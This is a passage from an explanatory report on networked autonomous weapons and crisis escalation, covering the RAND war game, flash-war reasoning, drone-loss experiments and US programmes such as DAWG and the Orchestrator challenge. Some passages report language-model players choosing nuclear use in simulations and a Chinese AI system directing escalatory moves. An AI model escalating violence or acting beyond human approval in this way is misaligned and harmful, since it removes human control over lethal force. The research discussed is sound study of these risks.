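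Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee. Engineers state a property, such as "no weapon attacks outside the approved area", and prove mathematically that the software satisfies it in every case their model allows, without running each one. Computer scientists have done this for robot swarms with simple rules, and for some kinds of rule they can show that a proof for a small group holds for any larger one. Such a proof could rule out the switching problem. The results are much weaker for software that recognises objects by camera, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of what a tank or a surrendering soldier looks like.

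A proof's value also depends on the property it establishes. Suppose engineers had proved that Patriot would attack a target as an anti-radiation missile only if the target met all the programmed criteria. Even if the proof were flawless, Patriot would still have shot down the Tornado, because the Tornado met those criteria.

Research on testing armed swarms is less informative than the work on simple robots. Golden Horde's live tests used no more than six bombs, and the only account of STM's 2026 strike with 20 Kargus is the company's own. Neither shows how often a group fails when an enemy is trying to make it fail. The Patriot's record is longer and more frankly documented. It shows that finding a flaw in testing is not enough, because tests had found the system's main weakness before the war and the Army still did not correct it.

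The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control. Hawley supports supervision but has come to doubt that people can do it reliably, because they must stay alert through long uneventful periods and then understand a crisis within seconds. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. A person supervising a swarm would have the same difficulty, with more machines to watch.

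The remaining safeguard is to abort when the links fail. It works best for weapons that have somewhere safe to go. A drone can fly home if it can still navigate, and a boat can stop if nothing is about to run into it. A glide bomb has to come down somewhere, so its planners must choose a failsafe point in advance and make sure that nobody is there. The rule has a clear military disadvantage, because an enemy could stop the whole attack just by jamming the links. In Ukraine, both sides want drones that keep operating without them.

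## The RAND war game on machine speed and escalation

Weapons that keep attacking when their links fail are hard for a commander to control. They are harder still to control in a crisis if the opponent also has them, because each side's machines will react to the other's. A RAND war game published in 2020 explored such a crisis and ended with a missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, after a series of steps that neither side had predicted.

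The underlying worry is the loss of crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Automated forces might start a fight by mistake, or a government might attack deliberately because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. The evidence for both dangers is mostly reasoning and small experiments.

### Where the time goes in an attack

An attack has six steps: detecting an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, assigning a weapon, striking, and assessing the damage. Tempo is how fast a force completes these steps compared with its opponent. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for a force that launches separate missiles from a base and for one whose networked munitions are already circling near the target.

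| Step | Missiles from a base | Networked munitions overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 | 2 |
| Identify | 3 | almost 0 |
| Decide | 3 | 3 |
| Assign | 2 | almost 0 |
| Strike | 10 | 1 |
| Assess | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 7 |

Half of the saving, nine minutes, comes from the shorter flight, and a munition with no network would save that time too if it were waiting overhead. Recognition software speeds up identification. Networking speeds up assignment because the munitions divide the targets among themselves. It also speeds up assessment because one munition's camera can check another's result.

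The human decision takes three minutes in both columns, but its share of the total rises from 12 to 43 per cent. A commander who wants more speed will now find it mainly by shortening or removing that decision. If a missile launcher drives away five minutes after it appears, the networked force can hit it in time only without human approval, because the strike takes six minutes with approval and three without.

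Human judgement therefore tends to move from the moment of attack to the orders given beforehand. An officer might approve strikes on any launcher in a given area until midnight, rather than a strike on one launcher. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that many fights between swarms would leave people no time to intervene, so software written in advance would determine how the weapons react. The officer can think more calmly beforehand, but doesn't yet know what the weapons will meet. If a ceasefire is agreed after the order is given, the weapons can't take account of it unless someone can still contact them.

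A force could use the time it saves to deliberate rather than to attack sooner. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster recognition of a missile launch could give leaders longer to respond. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and identifying it takes three, leaders have seven minutes left, but if software identifies it within seconds, they have nearly ten. People under time pressure rely more on quick, intuitive judgement, so the extra minutes could matter a good deal.

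### How RAND's game escalated

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, is an exploratory study built around a game set in a future East Asia. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong described a setting in which the United States and its allies Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance a dominant China, and every country involved had autonomous systems. The designers wanted to find out whether events can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

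Players could choose different autonomy settings for their systems, and they used these to signal resolve as well as to fight. A fleet that will fire without waiting for orders is a kind of threat, because its government has given up some of its ability to hold back. In the game, China also had a central AI system, Laoshi, to support its decisions.

Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation summarised the moves in December 2020. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but this made little difference because the carrier was so old-fashioned. China simply watched as Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy.

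China's AI next directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations, and Japan lost an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

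Before the game, Wong's team had speculated that machines might destroy one another without anyone much caring. This happened up to a point, but "the first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature," Wong said.

RAND's explanation, as the foundation reports it, is that the risk of escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is in danger. Escalation is less likely when people decide and mostly machines are exposed, because people can hold back and losing a machine matters less. It is much more likely when machines decide and people are exposed. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the riskier one. The safer arrangement also made the allies lose the initiative, so a government could reasonably conclude that being cautious means losing.

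### Was speed to blame?

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls escalation inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but doesn't realise that it is crossing an opponent's red line. Escalation is accidental when the state never meant to take the step, for example because equipment malfunctioned.

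The turning points in the foundation's summary look inadvertent, but they are hard to attribute to speed. A blockade and a submarine campaign normally take days or weeks, long enough for one government to ask another what it is doing. It seems to have mattered more that the Americans couldn't interpret a decision made by a machine, and that attacking uncrewed targets seemed to carry few consequences. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that governments send in a crisis, especially signals meant to calm it, and slower machines would have the same weakness.

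The game is good evidence that a crisis could develop in this way. Wong values games for raising possibilities that nobody had thought of, and cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that even intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. But one game can't show how often such a crisis would escalate, because the first one played might escalate even if only one in 20 did. And without a second game in which the same players face the same crisis with human staffs and crewed ships, it can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of the players or the scenario.

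### The flash war argument

A flash war is a rapid escalation caused by automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. Military competition is one reason to take the risk seriously. Altmann and Sauer quote Scharre's suggestion that winning in swarm combat may depend more on having the best algorithms for coordination and quick reaction than on having the best aircraft. If so, both sides have a reason to let software react without waiting for people.

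If two such swarms patrolled close to each other during a crisis, each would have a split second to respond to signs of an attack, or it might lose the chance. Altmann and Sauer point out that one swarm might start shooting because it mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or because the other side turned suddenly.

Restraint on one side may not prevent escalation. Suppose that Red's software fires an average of 0.8 shots for each incoming shot, and Blue's fires 1.5. The exchange grows when the product of these numbers exceeds one, and here it is 1.2. If a fault makes Red fire 10 shots, Blue fires 15, Red fires 12 and Blue fires 18, so each round is 20 per cent larger than the last. After 13 rounds the exchange is more than ten times its original size, and at four seconds a round this takes less than a minute. Red's programmers chose a restrained setting without knowing Blue's.

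Automated markets have already behaved like this. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened. High-speed trading programs helped cause the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, when automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer stress that no authority can suspend a war in the same way.

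During the Cold War, people could stop a false alarm from escalating. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction and reported it as one. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which left some time to check a warning, whereas two swarms a few kilometres apart would leave almost no time.

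Horowitz argued in 2019, and again in 2026, that fear of speed may be dangerous even if no machine makes a mistake. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his view that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. A government that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may plan to launch its nuclear weapons as soon as it has warning of an attack, or give lower-ranking commanders authority to do so. He expects states to take the greatest risks with automation when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

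Horowitz also gives the opposing argument that leaders dislike limiting their own options and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have reasons to keep dangerous automation out of service. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues observed that accidents had often raised tensions between states but had not led to escalation. This is encouraging, though people still controlled the response in most of those accidents. Patriot also shows that an army can field a system even after its own tests have found weaknesses in it.

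Flight times and limited supplies of weapons also limit the danger. If each shot took ten minutes to arrive and neither side reacted until it was hit, the 13 rounds above would last more than four hours. A flash war needs opposing forces that are close together, or software that is allowed to fire in response to a launch or a suspicious manoeuvre, before a hit. Altmann and Sauer, who both belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control, accept that their escalation argument doesn't apply if only one side has such weapons.

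The remaining danger is realistic for ships and drones that shadow each other in disputed waters, though it is narrower than the phrase "flash war" suggests. Governments can reduce it because they decide what their software may treat as an attack. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, so that states could share information before an accident escalates. CNAS, the think tank where Scharre worked, suggested in 2024 that the United States could benefit from adopting such rules for uncrewed systems even if China doesn't agree to them.

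### Why firing first can pay

A deliberate first strike is a different problem, because it can be tempting even when all the software works perfectly. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes devised a simple model of missile fights between warships that shows why. In this salvo model, a side's losses are

(weapons arriving − weapons stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable one launcher

Suppose two sides, Red and Blue, have three launchers each. Each launcher can fire four weapons and stop three incoming ones, and one hit disables it. If Red fires first, 12 weapons arrive and Blue stops nine. The remaining three disable all of Blue's launchers, and Red loses nothing. The outcome would be reversed if Blue fired first.

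If each launcher fires only three weapons, the defenders stop all nine that arrive, and striking first achieves nothing. Adding one weapon per launcher turns a safe standoff into one in which each side could lose everything by waiting. A small upgrade might therefore alarm an opponent far more than the side making it expects.

With four weapons per launcher, even a poor first strike would benefit Red. If it disabled just one of Blue's three launchers, the other two could fire only eight weapons in return, and Red's defences can stop nine.

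Blue could protect itself by firing as soon as it detects Red's launch. Both sides would then lose all three launchers, which ought to deter a deliberate attack. But if Blue's sensors are wrong, Blue would start a war. Quick reactions can make a surprise attack less attractive but a false alarm much more dangerous, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to strengthen the temptation to attack first, because swarms are hard to defend against, put few of the attacker's own people at risk and may be cheap. In Hughes's terms, coordination gets more weapons through by having them arrive together from several directions. Coordination can also help the defence. If interceptors shared targets, so that each launcher could stop four weapons, the first strike of 12 would fail completely.

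In the model, every weapon works, the defenders are always ready, and both sides know the numbers. Real commanders would be unsure of all three. Uncertainty might make an attacker hesitate, but a government that suspects its defences are weak could become more anxious to fire before it loses its launchers.

### Would cheap, scattered weapons survive?

There is a good argument that cheap weapons will make first strikes less attractive. A force that keeps its weapons on a few expensive launchers gives the enemy a few valuable targets. If Blue spread its 12 weapons across 12 lorries that together could still stop nine attackers, Red's salvo would destroy three lorries. Red would have used all its weapons, and Blue would still have nine.

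Cooperative targeting can reduce this protection. Suppose the 12 lorries have no defences and Red knows where all of them are. If 12 weapons chose their targets at random, they would hit an average of 12 × (1 − (11/12)^12), or about 7.8 lorries. Weapons that divided the targets among themselves could hit all 12.

Survival then depends on whether Red can find the lorries, and the best available comparison is with mobile nuclear missiles. Horowitz accepts that drones and software could track these missiles better than before. But an attacker would have to follow them all at once across a large country, pass their positions to the strike force and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

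Cheap drones should be at least as hard to find once they have left their depots. But in peacetime many will presumably sit in warehouses, where one strike could destroy hundreds. Sending them out in a crisis would protect them but might look like preparation for an attack. Dispersal is more reassuring if a force practises it routinely.

A first strike is also worth the risk only if it is decisive, and a strike by swarms may not be. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, Holliday et al., 2026) describes a war game on using long-range underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones showed promise for surveillance before the fighting and for swarming attacks in chokepoints, but were vulnerable in the shallow, narrow waters of the Taiwan Strait. Garlauskas and colleagues judged them useful but not decisive. The study concerned slow underwater vehicles and wasn't about escalation, so it is only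 indirect evidence against the idea that swarms would tempt states to strike first.

### When nobody is aboard

The most direct experimental evidence suggests that people respond to losing a machine with more restraint than the flash war argument implies. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 participants who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to plan an American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard. Participants were assigned at random, and the scenario was otherwise identical.

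All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven games is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three strike recommendations would have had only a 1 in 35 chance of coming from exactly the three teams that lost a crew.

The teams' discussions help explain this. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still wanted to discourage further attacks, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued.

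Some real incidents fit the pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million U.S. Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

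The RAND game is broadly consistent with this. The allies did not respond to the loss of uncrewed machines with an all-out attack, and the violence rose sharply after people died. But the drone losses did lead the allies to sink a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, particularly if they weaken a force's ability to fight.

These experiments don't test machine speed. The players' restraint came out of half an hour of conversation, which a flash war would leave no time for. The drone was also a single unarmed aircraft flown by a person. Losing a swarm that a fleet relied on for defence could seem much more like losing the fleet itself.

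If governments respond mildly to the loss of drones, their opponents may shoot down more of them, and Lin-Greenberg reports evidence of this from another war game. Drones also make it easier to send forces into a dispute. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports his conclusion that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. The overall risk depends on which effect is stronger. If incidents became three times as common and each was half as likely to turn into a serious crisis, there would be 50 per cent more serious crises.

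Remote control may also deprive people of information that would lead them to show restraint. Breaking Defense (2024) described an expert exercise set six years ahead, in which the United States and China both sent large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft into the South China Sea. According to the article, remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works. In an unexpected encounter, a crew nearby might notice that the other side was in difficulty and not attacking, whereas a distant operator might see only a boat changing course.

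### Newer games, with AI as a player

Some recent experiments use language models as players, which allows many more games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, set in 2026. The crisis involved an American carrier group, many small Chinese militia vessels and a hypothetical AI-enabled weapon. One analysis found considerable overlap between the answers of people and models. This is relevant to whether models can stand in for people in a war game, but it does not show what effect fast weapons would have on a crisis.

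*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives a good reason to be careful with all such results. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players avoided war in the first version, and again when the analysts gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

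An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. League and Dawson suggest that the goals a game gives its players may explain such results better than any tendency of the models to escalate. They ran each of their three versions only a few times, which they concede is too few to test this explanation conclusively. More runs of the same model would not be enough either, because every run would share that model's biases. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the players' goals and whether they choose moves from a menu.

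Their point also applies to human games. RAND's game began with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region, and that aim may have contributed as much to the missile attack as the machines did. An experimenter could test the effect of speed by keeping the scenario and the players' goals fixed, and giving some teams ten minutes to approve each response and others ten seconds.

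## The United States: from Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command

RAND set its war game in a future where every country involved had autonomous forces. The United States has been trying to build such a force quickly since August 2023, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. By December 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Replicator with a far larger plan that included a new military command, but Congress had granted very little of the money for it.

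### Replicator and its successor

Hicks presented Replicator as a way to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. American weapons tend to be few and expensive, and in a war over Taiwan they would have to operate far from home. The programme was to buy "attritable" machines, cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them.

By most accounts, Replicator had delivered hundreds of machines instead of thousands when its deadline passed in August 2025. The Pentagon kept much of the programme secret, so the exact shortfall is hard to establish. Delivering thousands would not in itself have produced a swarm.

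The Trump administration folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Its director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, is also vice-commander of US Special Operations Command. In Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*, Marks described visiting special forces soldiers in Alabama who were using six to eight drone systems in one exercise, each requiring different skills. He wants to standardise on one or two, which would save training time. Standardisation also matters for coordination, because drones must be able to exchange messages to divide targets among themselves. He declined to describe DAWG's own systems because they are all classified.

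Marks also argued that the United States is losing on cost, because an adversary can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since one small drone would rarely sink a warship, but a defender who fires a million-dollar interceptor at a cheap drone still spends more than the attacker.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which the Pentagon hopes to establish by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is to have "service-like authorities". The US Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands direct them in operations. A command with some of the powers of a service could buy drones as well as decide how to fight with them.

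Hegseth drew his justification from the war in Ukraine, which in his view proves that armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly, not that any one type of drone wins wars. An interim team called Project Agincourt is to bring soldiers and engineers together to change equipment in short cycles. It is named after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army.

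Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the team set its deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November. The services were to receive directions on careers in robotics by 4 December. Talks with Congress about the command's legal powers are due by 31 December, and the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Creating a new unified combatant command requires legislation. Without it, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so a headquarters with weaker powers might open anyway.

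In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a similar command, led by a four-star officer, in its version of the annual defence policy bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported that the bill would permit but not require the Pentagon to create the command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the provision as a mandate. The magazine's account is probably right, because it makes the distinction explicitly. The provision was not law by early December.

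AFA, an association that supports the US Air Force and Space Force, opposes a separate command. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who heads its research institute, argues that such a command would separate autonomous systems from the commanders responsible for the outcome of a battle. The association has an interest in protecting the services' control of their drones, but the objection is reasonable, particularly for weapons that must work alongside crewed aircraft and ordinary missiles.

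The best argument for the command is that the services end up with incompatible machines when they buy separately. But a common buyer could fix that without also running operations, and Hegseth has already moved toward one. In July he ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to top leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

### Money requested and money granted

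DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. Only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so Republicans would not need Democratic votes.

Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, gave three reasons for seeking most of the money through reconciliation in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. He said reconciliation gives the Pentagon more flexibility over when to commit the money, suits a one-off increase, and suits fast-changing technology. But if the bill failed and Congress granted only the base amount, DAWG would get less than 2 per cent of its request.

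Most of the $53.6 billion was not for coordination. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks it down as follows:

| Purpose | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, the Pentagon's usual term for machines that work together, accounts for about 8 per cent of the money. That would still be 20 times DAWG's entire 2026 budget, and software is cheaper than aircraft, so a small share need not mean a low priority. But the plan is mainly about quantity. Hegseth spoke in October of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later.

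Oliverio describes the $53.6 billion as money for an initiative called Drone Dominance, separate from the roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding that Hegseth was seeking. Breaking Defense describes the $53.6 billion as DAWG's own reconciliation request. Because both sources give the same figure to the decimal, they are very probably referring to the same money, and adding the two amounts together would be a mistake.

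The reconciliation bill stalled mainly because of resistance among Republicans. The Pentagon wanted the bill to provide $350 billion for defence as a whole. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reports that House Republicans proposed $60 billion in July and that the House adopted the budget resolution containing it by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections. If DAWG's share had stayed the same as in the $350 billion plan, it would have received about $9.2 billion of the $60 billion.

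The elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January. On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before then, and Hegseth called that amount the minimum (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was unsure whether there were enough votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass massive defense bill*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (quoted in Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

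Senate appropriators offered less through the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG, spread across the services. If this comes on top of the $1 billion base request, the total would be $4 billion, about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for but nearly 18 times DAWG's 2026 funding. The bill was still a committee draft in mid-November.

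| DAWG funding | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Granted |
| Fiscal 2027, ordinary budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| Fiscal 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Requested; no bill passed |
| Senate appropriators' addition | $3 billion | In a committee bill, not law |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for lasting needs with one-off money. Companies are more likely to build factories if they expect orders every year. The committee also notes that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation package, the Pentagon had committed only half of it, which weakens the argument that such money helps the Pentagon move fast.

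The command faces the same problem as DAWG. Its start-up money was also to come from the reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). Some work on networked munitions, however, depends less on either organisation. The Senate draft includes $1.9 billion for several new munitions, among them the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, cheap cruise missiles that the Air Force hopes will cooperate in flight.

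### The Orchestrator challenge

One person can't steer hundreds of drones individually, and a force that buys them from many companies may need a different control system for each company's drones. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, DAWG and the US Navy launched a competition worth up to $100 million for software to solve both problems. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into orders that machines can carry out.

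Suppose a commander says, "Search the bay until six, keep two boats at the harbour mouth, and stay a mile away from the ferry route." The software has to work out which vehicles are available, turn the places into coordinates, and convert the ferry route into a forbidden area and six o'clock into a stopping time. It then splits the job into tasks and sends each vehicle instructions in a format it can read. Finally, it should report its plan in plain language so the commander can catch a misunderstanding before the boats move.

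Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG at the time, wanted operators to describe effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also said the person in charge must always understand what the system is doing and why. In the same statement he called for greater speed and tempo, which can conflict with that requirement. If the software's summary of a complicated plan takes a minute to read and the target will be gone in 30 seconds, the commander must either approve the plan without fully understanding it or lose the target.

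An orchestrator could use either central or distributed control, but only distributed control could amount to the kind of cooperative targeting that Golden Horde's bombs used. The launch notice calls for fleet-level coordination but does not specify how much the vehicles must decide among themselves.

Companies had less than two weeks to apply, and any that failed a stage would drop out. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, summarising reporting by Bloomberg, describes five phases over six months, progressing from software to real-world tests. Later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them.

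Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI, which had just announced a merger, entered together and were reportedly working on the whole project. OpenAI took part through a partner, Applied Intuition, and limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. Its technology was not to operate the swarm, select targets or control weapons. Google's proposal was among the successful submissions, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

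OpenAI's limit is clear for some orders and much less clear for others. If an officer says "send drone four to these coordinates", translation involves almost no judgement. If the officer says "stop anything leaving the harbour", the software has to interpret "stop" and "anything", and may turn a vague sentence into a list of boats to attack. A model that only translates could then have a large influence on who gets hit. Requiring the model to ask for clarification, and a person to approve the resulting list, would keep the limit meaningful, but would take time.

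Several defence officials had a related worry about putting generative AI, which produces text and speech, into weapons. They told Bloomberg that the AI should only translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour.

In April Hurst said DAWG was testing orchestration tools with companies, so some of the work had reached live trials. Six months from the launch would have fallen in the summer, but it is unclear which entrants, if any, reached the phases that involved targets. The secrecy around DAWG's systems may keep any detailed results from the public.

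### US drones in the war with Iran

American forces used uncrewed systems against Iran in 2026, in the war the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. These systems included LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, writes in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare* that uncrewed vessels struck enemy targets, carried out reconnaissance and cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

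Wicker does not explain how the vessels were controlled. Vessels clearing mines can coordinate, for example by taking over the lane of one that breaks down, but planners can also assign each vessel a lane in advance. In a report on the new command, Vincent mentions "drone swarms" in conflicts around the Middle East but doesn't specify whose drones they were or whether they exchanged data. It is therefore unclear whether American drones coordinated over Iran or only flew in large numbers.

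The war strengthened the case for cheap weapons. Mesa cites a Congressional Research Service finding that munitions spending in the campaign had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". A force running out of expensive missiles has a reason to buy thousands of cheap drones, even if the drones do not communicate with one another.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), nobody has to control the weapon by hand or approve each strike, and a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch it. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the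 circumstances. It does not support a treaty banning such weapons.

The testing requirements are stricter. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must stop or seek further input from an operator. If a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, the weapon must go through testing again.

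A weapon subject to the directive's special review needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an "urgent military need", but Congress now requires notification of any waiver. Until the end of 2029, it also requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

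The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it publicly in January 2023. Experts told Breaking Defense at the time that the revision clarified the review procedure without adding major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision could look like extra regulation but was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum set a 90-day deadline of 3 September for a new version and required yearly reviews after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as part of adopting AI faster, but also calls for robust and controllable systems. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so lawmakers could learn of a revision before the public does.

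Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friends or civilians, so that the host country would withdraw permission to use its bases. Gallego also asked whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

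Patriot's record makes the risk to friendly forces easy to believe. The fear of deliberate manipulation is more speculative.

### Does the directive suit large swarms?

The directive's general rules can apply to a group of any size. A commander can set an area and a time limit for 500 drones as well as for one, and the directive allows weapons to select targets without a working link to an operator. Just Security therefore argues that the directive's definitions should be updated but don't need an overhaul.

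Its rules are harder to apply when software combines weapons in new ways. Suppose a unit has ten types of drone, each already tested and approved, and a new orchestrator lets them share targets. Every drone may still pass its own test while the group sends five drones to one target and none to another. Reviewers could treat the drones and the software as one weapon system, which the basic requirement for realistic testing seems to allow. But they would have to decide which combinations count as a new system, since a unit might assemble a different mixture every week.

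*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes changing the definition so that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring an orchestrator under review even if it ran on a computer far from any drone. The change could also cover much ordinary command software, so the Pentagon would need to separate programs that help choose targets from those that only display a map.

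Frequent updates may cause more trouble than the definitions. Project Agincourt is meant to help soldiers and engineers adapt their equipment quickly, as Ukrainian units do. If engineers change the software every two weeks and a full test takes six weeks, the tested version is three updates old when the results arrive. Waiving senior review would not solve this, because the software would still need testing.

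Engineers could retest small changes in simulation and run live trials only for changes to how the group selects or divides targets. That seems a reasonable compromise if the simulation includes lost links, decoys and several types of drone at once.

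## China: drone swarm demonstrations and military doctrine

American officials justify much of their drone spending by pointing to China. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also has a doctrine in which artificial intelligence defines the next era of war. But most public information about Chinese swarms comes from state media, state-owned companies and the PLA's newspaper, and the PLA has not fought a war since 1979.

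### What state television showed

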